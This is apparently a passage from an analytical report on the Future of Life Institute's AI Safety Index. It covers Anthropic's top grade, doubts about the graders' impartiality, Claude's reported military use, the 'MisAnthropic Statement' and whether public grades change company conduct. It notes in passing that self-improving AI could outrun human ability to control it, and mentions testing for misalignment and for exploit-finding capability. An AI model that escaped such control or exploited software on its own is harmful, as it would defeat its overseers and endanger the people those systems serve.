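FLI warns that poor disclosure is hard to tell from poor practice, a problem that mostly concerns the companies below Anthropic. A company that discloses little may be safer than its grade suggests, so Anthropic's real lead could be smaller than the chart implies. For Anthropic, the greater concern is that its grade may be too high, because a company can write good policies and not follow them. The July panel found that the treatment of whistleblowers didn't match the written policy at several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. FLI doesn't name Anthropic among them.

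FLI's grades leave out how much companies invest in protecting their models' weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. That investment may matter as much as many things FLI does grade. FLI also concedes that it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, argues that since its first safety policy Anthropic has concentrated on possible catastrophes and neglected harm from today's AI, including ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have used Claude in fraud schemes and in attempts to create malware, and cybersecurity researchers say someone recently used it to steal Mexican government data. The Index partly addresses Khlaaf's criticism, since its current harms domain covers present-day behavior and Anthropic leads it. But only some of the tests touch on ordinary errors, and FLI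 treats benchmark results as "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture".

In July, one reviewer raised the possibility of "safety-washing", in which companies market their products as safer than the alternatives even though the differences on the largest risks are marginal. The winter scores fit this description, since Anthropic led OpenAI by only 0.22 points in existential safety.

Careful practice is also not the same as low risk. How dangerous a company is depends on what its models can do as well as on its precautions. As a rough formula:

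expected harm = harm the model could do × chance that the precautions fail

If a company halves the chance of failure while its models become able to do three times as much harm, the expected harm rises by half. This may be happening at Anthropic. Its Mythos model, announced in 2026, can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. The company's overall score has barely moved over the last three editions, while its models have become much more capable. Unless the panel raised its standards just as fast, Anthropic is now more dangerous than it was when it earned a similar score in earlier editions.

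### Whether the graders are impartial

FLI is open about its policy goals. Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* lists some of the public figures who signed FLI's October 2025 statement against superintelligence, including Prince Harry, the former Trump aide Steve Bannon and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In the same article, Max Tegmark calls for "an FDA for AI", meaning a regulator whose approval companies would need before selling a model, as drugmakers do for medicines in the US. FLI also picks the graders and the indicators, two of which reward companies for answering its survey and endorsing its statement.

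Those two items can't explain Anthropic's first place. If reviewers weighted the ten information sharing indicators equally, a company with an A+ on both items would gain this much over a company with an F on both:

(2/10 × 4.3) / 6 = 0.14 points

Anthropic and OpenAI both answered the winter survey, so of the two items, only the endorsement could have contributed to Anthropic's 0.36-point lead, and it could have added at most 0.07 points. Reviewers can choose their own weights, but to produce the whole lead, the endorsement would have had to make up half of the information sharing grade, with Anthropic getting an A+ on it and OpenAI an F. Lower in the ranking, Z.ai finished only 0.02 points ahead of Meta, so the survey and the endorsement could easily have decided their order.

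The outside panel is the main safeguard against bias. The Future of Life Institute also publishes the grading sheets and the companies' survey answers, so critics can check whether the institute left out or misdescribed anything. They can't check how any individual expert judged the evidence.

FLI is linked to Anthropic through its co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who led the company's first large funding round in 2021. But FLI's leaders openly criticize the company. In FLI's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tegmark calls Anthropic the "most guilty of all the AI companies endangering everyone to enrich themselves". Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build better AI, which then builds even better AI.

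Tegmark, FLI's chief executive Anthony Aguirre and its head of government affairs, Jason Van Beek, also signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a November 2026 public declaration that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". So did Dylan Hadfield-Menell and David Krueger, two of the eight experts on the panel behind the January chart.

They signed a year after the winter grading, and their opinions may have hardened in the meantime. Even so, it would be odd to suspect this group of favoring Anthropic. The company may have more reason to worry about the next edition, because Krueger has served on every panel so far. If he serves again, Anthropic could fairly ask whether someone who has publicly declared it unsafe will grade it with an open mind.

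### Whether the best of eight is good enough

According to FLI, first place does not mean that Anthropic is safe. Its July report describes even the strongest companies as "far from meeting adequate safety expectations", and one reviewer judged Anthropic's plan for limiting existential risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". The December report was at least as critical of the leading companies.

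Some people at Anthropic also think the danger is very high. The Future of Life Institute quotes Evan Hubinger, whom it describes as the company's head of alignment, as saying there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. His estimate is for AI in general, not for Anthropic's models. But if he is even roughly right, being more careful than seven competitors is a very low standard for safety.

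The usual defense is that somebody will build extremely powerful AI anyway, so the most careful company should get there first. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

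Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, addresses the same defense in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He doesn't claim to know whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you could do it more safely than others. But he argues that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances. Anthropic can point to its public call in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down. Soares is not persuaded that its leaders are being frank. According to him, when an interviewer asked the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether AI could kill all humans, the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong is "not all that high".

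First place means that the panel saw better precautions at Anthropic than at its rivals. Whether the world is safer with Anthropic in it also depends on how much the company speeds up the AI race. None of the Index's 37 indicators measures that, so the Index can't settle this argument. FLI's leaders evidently believe that the effect is large. They cite a report by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, as evidence that Anthropic's pursuit of self-improving AI has nearly doubled the pace of AI development. This helps explain why Tegmark calls Anthropic the guiltiest company of all even though his own institute ranks it first.

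### Military use of Claude

The winter edition had no indicator on military use. FLI added one in July 2026, and Anthropic was the only company whose military work the reviewers explicitly considered in their comments.

FLI writes that what the panel called "questionable military engagements" include a "reported link" to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but doesn't claim to have confirmed the link. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, traces the claim to a Washington Post story from March and says around 120 girls were killed. Krishan gives no evidence that Claude picked out the school and doesn't say what the model did in planning the strike.

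Bloomberg asked Amodei about this, and he said he didn't know how the military had used the system. He said such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision.

Those red lines rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In February Anthropic held to them by refusing the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models, and it lost the contract as a result. FLI's reviewers gave it credit for "good hard red lines" on issues such as domestic surveillance. But the lines don't cover AI that helps people choose targets. FLI's Sabina Nong told Krishan that even if Claude had made a mistake in Minab, it would not have crossed a red line. FLI now recommends that Anthropic set stronger safeguards for military use.

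Amodei's answer is consistent with Anthropic's policy. But if Anthropic doesn't know how a customer used Claude, neither FLI nor anyone else can find out by reading the company's documents, however honest they are.

The criticism had little visible effect on the grade. Anthropic's mark for current harms rose from a C+ to a B- in the same edition. Military use is now one of nine indicators in that domain, so with equal weights it would be worth at most 0.08 points of the overall score. Even if military use counted for more, the ranking of the leaders might not change much, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also abandoned earlier bans on it. xAI is committed to deploying its systems for the military "without ideological constraints".

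### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement. The nonprofit's announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), contrasts Anthropic's "safety" branding with a "reckless attempt" to build self-improving AI and consolidate power. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists three charges that the Center made:

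- Anthropic warns that self-improving AI is dangerous but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
- In February it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promises to pause on its own.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Anthropic's own statements support much of the charge about self-improvement. In September Amodei wrote that it "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" and that companies should pursue it very carefully, if at all. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's filing for the share sale discloses that Claude writes over 90% of its own code. Anthropic also warns in the filing that it may "imminently" reach the point its policy defines as a dramatic acceleration of progress by AI. These disclosures suggest that Anthropic is close to building what it warns about, though they don't prove that it is boasting, because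 a company selling shares has to disclose such facts.

Nobody seriously disputes that Anthropic has dropped its pause promise. Bug.hr's *Složili su se i oni koji se nikad ne slažu* ("Even those who never agree have agreed") gives the company's reason, which is that a pause by one developer achieves little if all the others carry on.

The record on lobbying is more mixed. Leaders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) complain that Anthropic would not back a landmark California bill until lawmakers had removed key provisions, and that Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked in October, would weaken state efforts. Yet in December 2025 FLI praised Anthropic as more supportive of AI safety laws than other US companies. The criticism and the praise are consistent if those companies lobbied harder against such laws.

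Much of the attention went to the signatories, who numbered about ninety at first. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, an economist, and Sheldon Lee Glashow, a physicist; the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl; three mathematicians who won the Fields Medal; and the Harvard law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. The founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the total had passed 1,000 by November 24.

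A list this broad is hard to dismiss as the work of one faction, but its members probably signed for different reasons. The signatories accuse Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", a charge that suits both people who want much stricter laws and people who want hardly any. Bug.hr points out that the psychologist Steven Pinker, another signatory, has for years mocked fears of extinction by AI, and that some signatories run companies that compete with Anthropic. In Bug's view, these signatories can be sincere without being impartial. Being famous in mathematics or law also doesn't mean that someone knows an AI company's safety practices well.

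Bug republished the January chart in February, so its readers saw Anthropic ranked first for safety and then, nine months later, denounced as unsafe. The ranking and the criticism are compatible. The signatories don't name any company as safer, and the introduction to their text describes Anthropic's rivals as racing toward superintelligence too. They object that Anthropic alone presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation to gain money and influence. Claude had the best overall result on the Center for AI Safety's own benchmarks in the winter edition, but a company can have the best-behaved model of its generation and still be taking unacceptable risks with the next one.

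Anthropic had answered a similar attack in September, after Coxon accused it of "gambling with our lives". In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks". The company also cited its tests for dangerous abilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy.

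FLI's grades support Anthropic's claim to have stronger safeguards than most competitors. Its reference to the policy is less convincing, because Anthropic had removed the policy's best-known commitment seven months earlier. Its openness about the risks doesn't answer the signatories, who object that Anthropic describes the danger accurately and goes ahead anyway. The share sale still raised more than $81 billion.

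### Whether public grades change what companies do

Tegmark told Tech Brew that even companies with the best intentions have an incentive to rush out products before their competitors. A public ranking is supposed to create some pressure against rushing, and that reason for publishing grades doesn't depend on any company being safe.

As evidence that the index works, Tegmark noted in December that four of the five American companies now answered FLI's survey and that Google had become more open about its whistleblowing policy. The share of companies answering rose from 33% in 2024 to 63% in winter 2025, then fell to 56% in July 2026. Anthropic's publication of its whistleblowing policy may be the best example of a company changing its conduct.

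FLI told each company in December what to improve and graded them again seven months later, which allows a tougher test. The table compares some of FLI's main requests with what it later found.

| Company | Request in December 2025 | Situation in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Measurable risk thresholds in its safety framework | FLI made the same request again |
| OpenAI | Measurable thresholds, and public positions that match its safety commitments | FLI made both requests again |
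| Google DeepMind | Measurable thresholds and clearer decision-making | FLI made both requests again |
| xAI | Broader risk testing, and procedures for acting on warning signs | "Gaping holes" in its testing, and still no such procedure |
| Z.ai | A published safety framework and whistleblowing policy | Neither published |
| Meta | Answers to the survey and more thorough testing | Answered the survey and ran more tests |
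| DeepSeek | A published safety framework and whistleblowing policy | Neither published |
| Alibaba Cloud | A published safety framework and whistleblowing policy | Neither published |

Meta is the only company that clearly met these requests, and it had new leadership. Seven months is a short time to rewrite a safety framework, and FLI credits several companies with progress on other points, such as Google DeepMind's wider coverage of manipulation and misalignment. But none of the three leaders has satisfied FLI on measurable thresholds, which would oblige a company to act when a test result crosses them. Companies seem more willing to expand their disclosures than to bind themselves to act.

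Even where safety practices improved, it is hard to know whether the grades were the reason. The Future of Life Institute itself links the fuller safety frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the US and the EU. There is also no good comparison group for judging whether grading helps. Before July, Mistral had never been graded and DeepSeek had been graded twice, yet neither had a published safety framework.

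The pause promises are the strongest evidence against relying on public pressure. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped theirs while FLI was grading the companies. Tegmark told Krishan that voluntary promises "were never going to be enough", and that people inside the companies feel trapped because a company that stopped would lose out to its competitors. He thinks only binding safety standards for every company can ultimately work.
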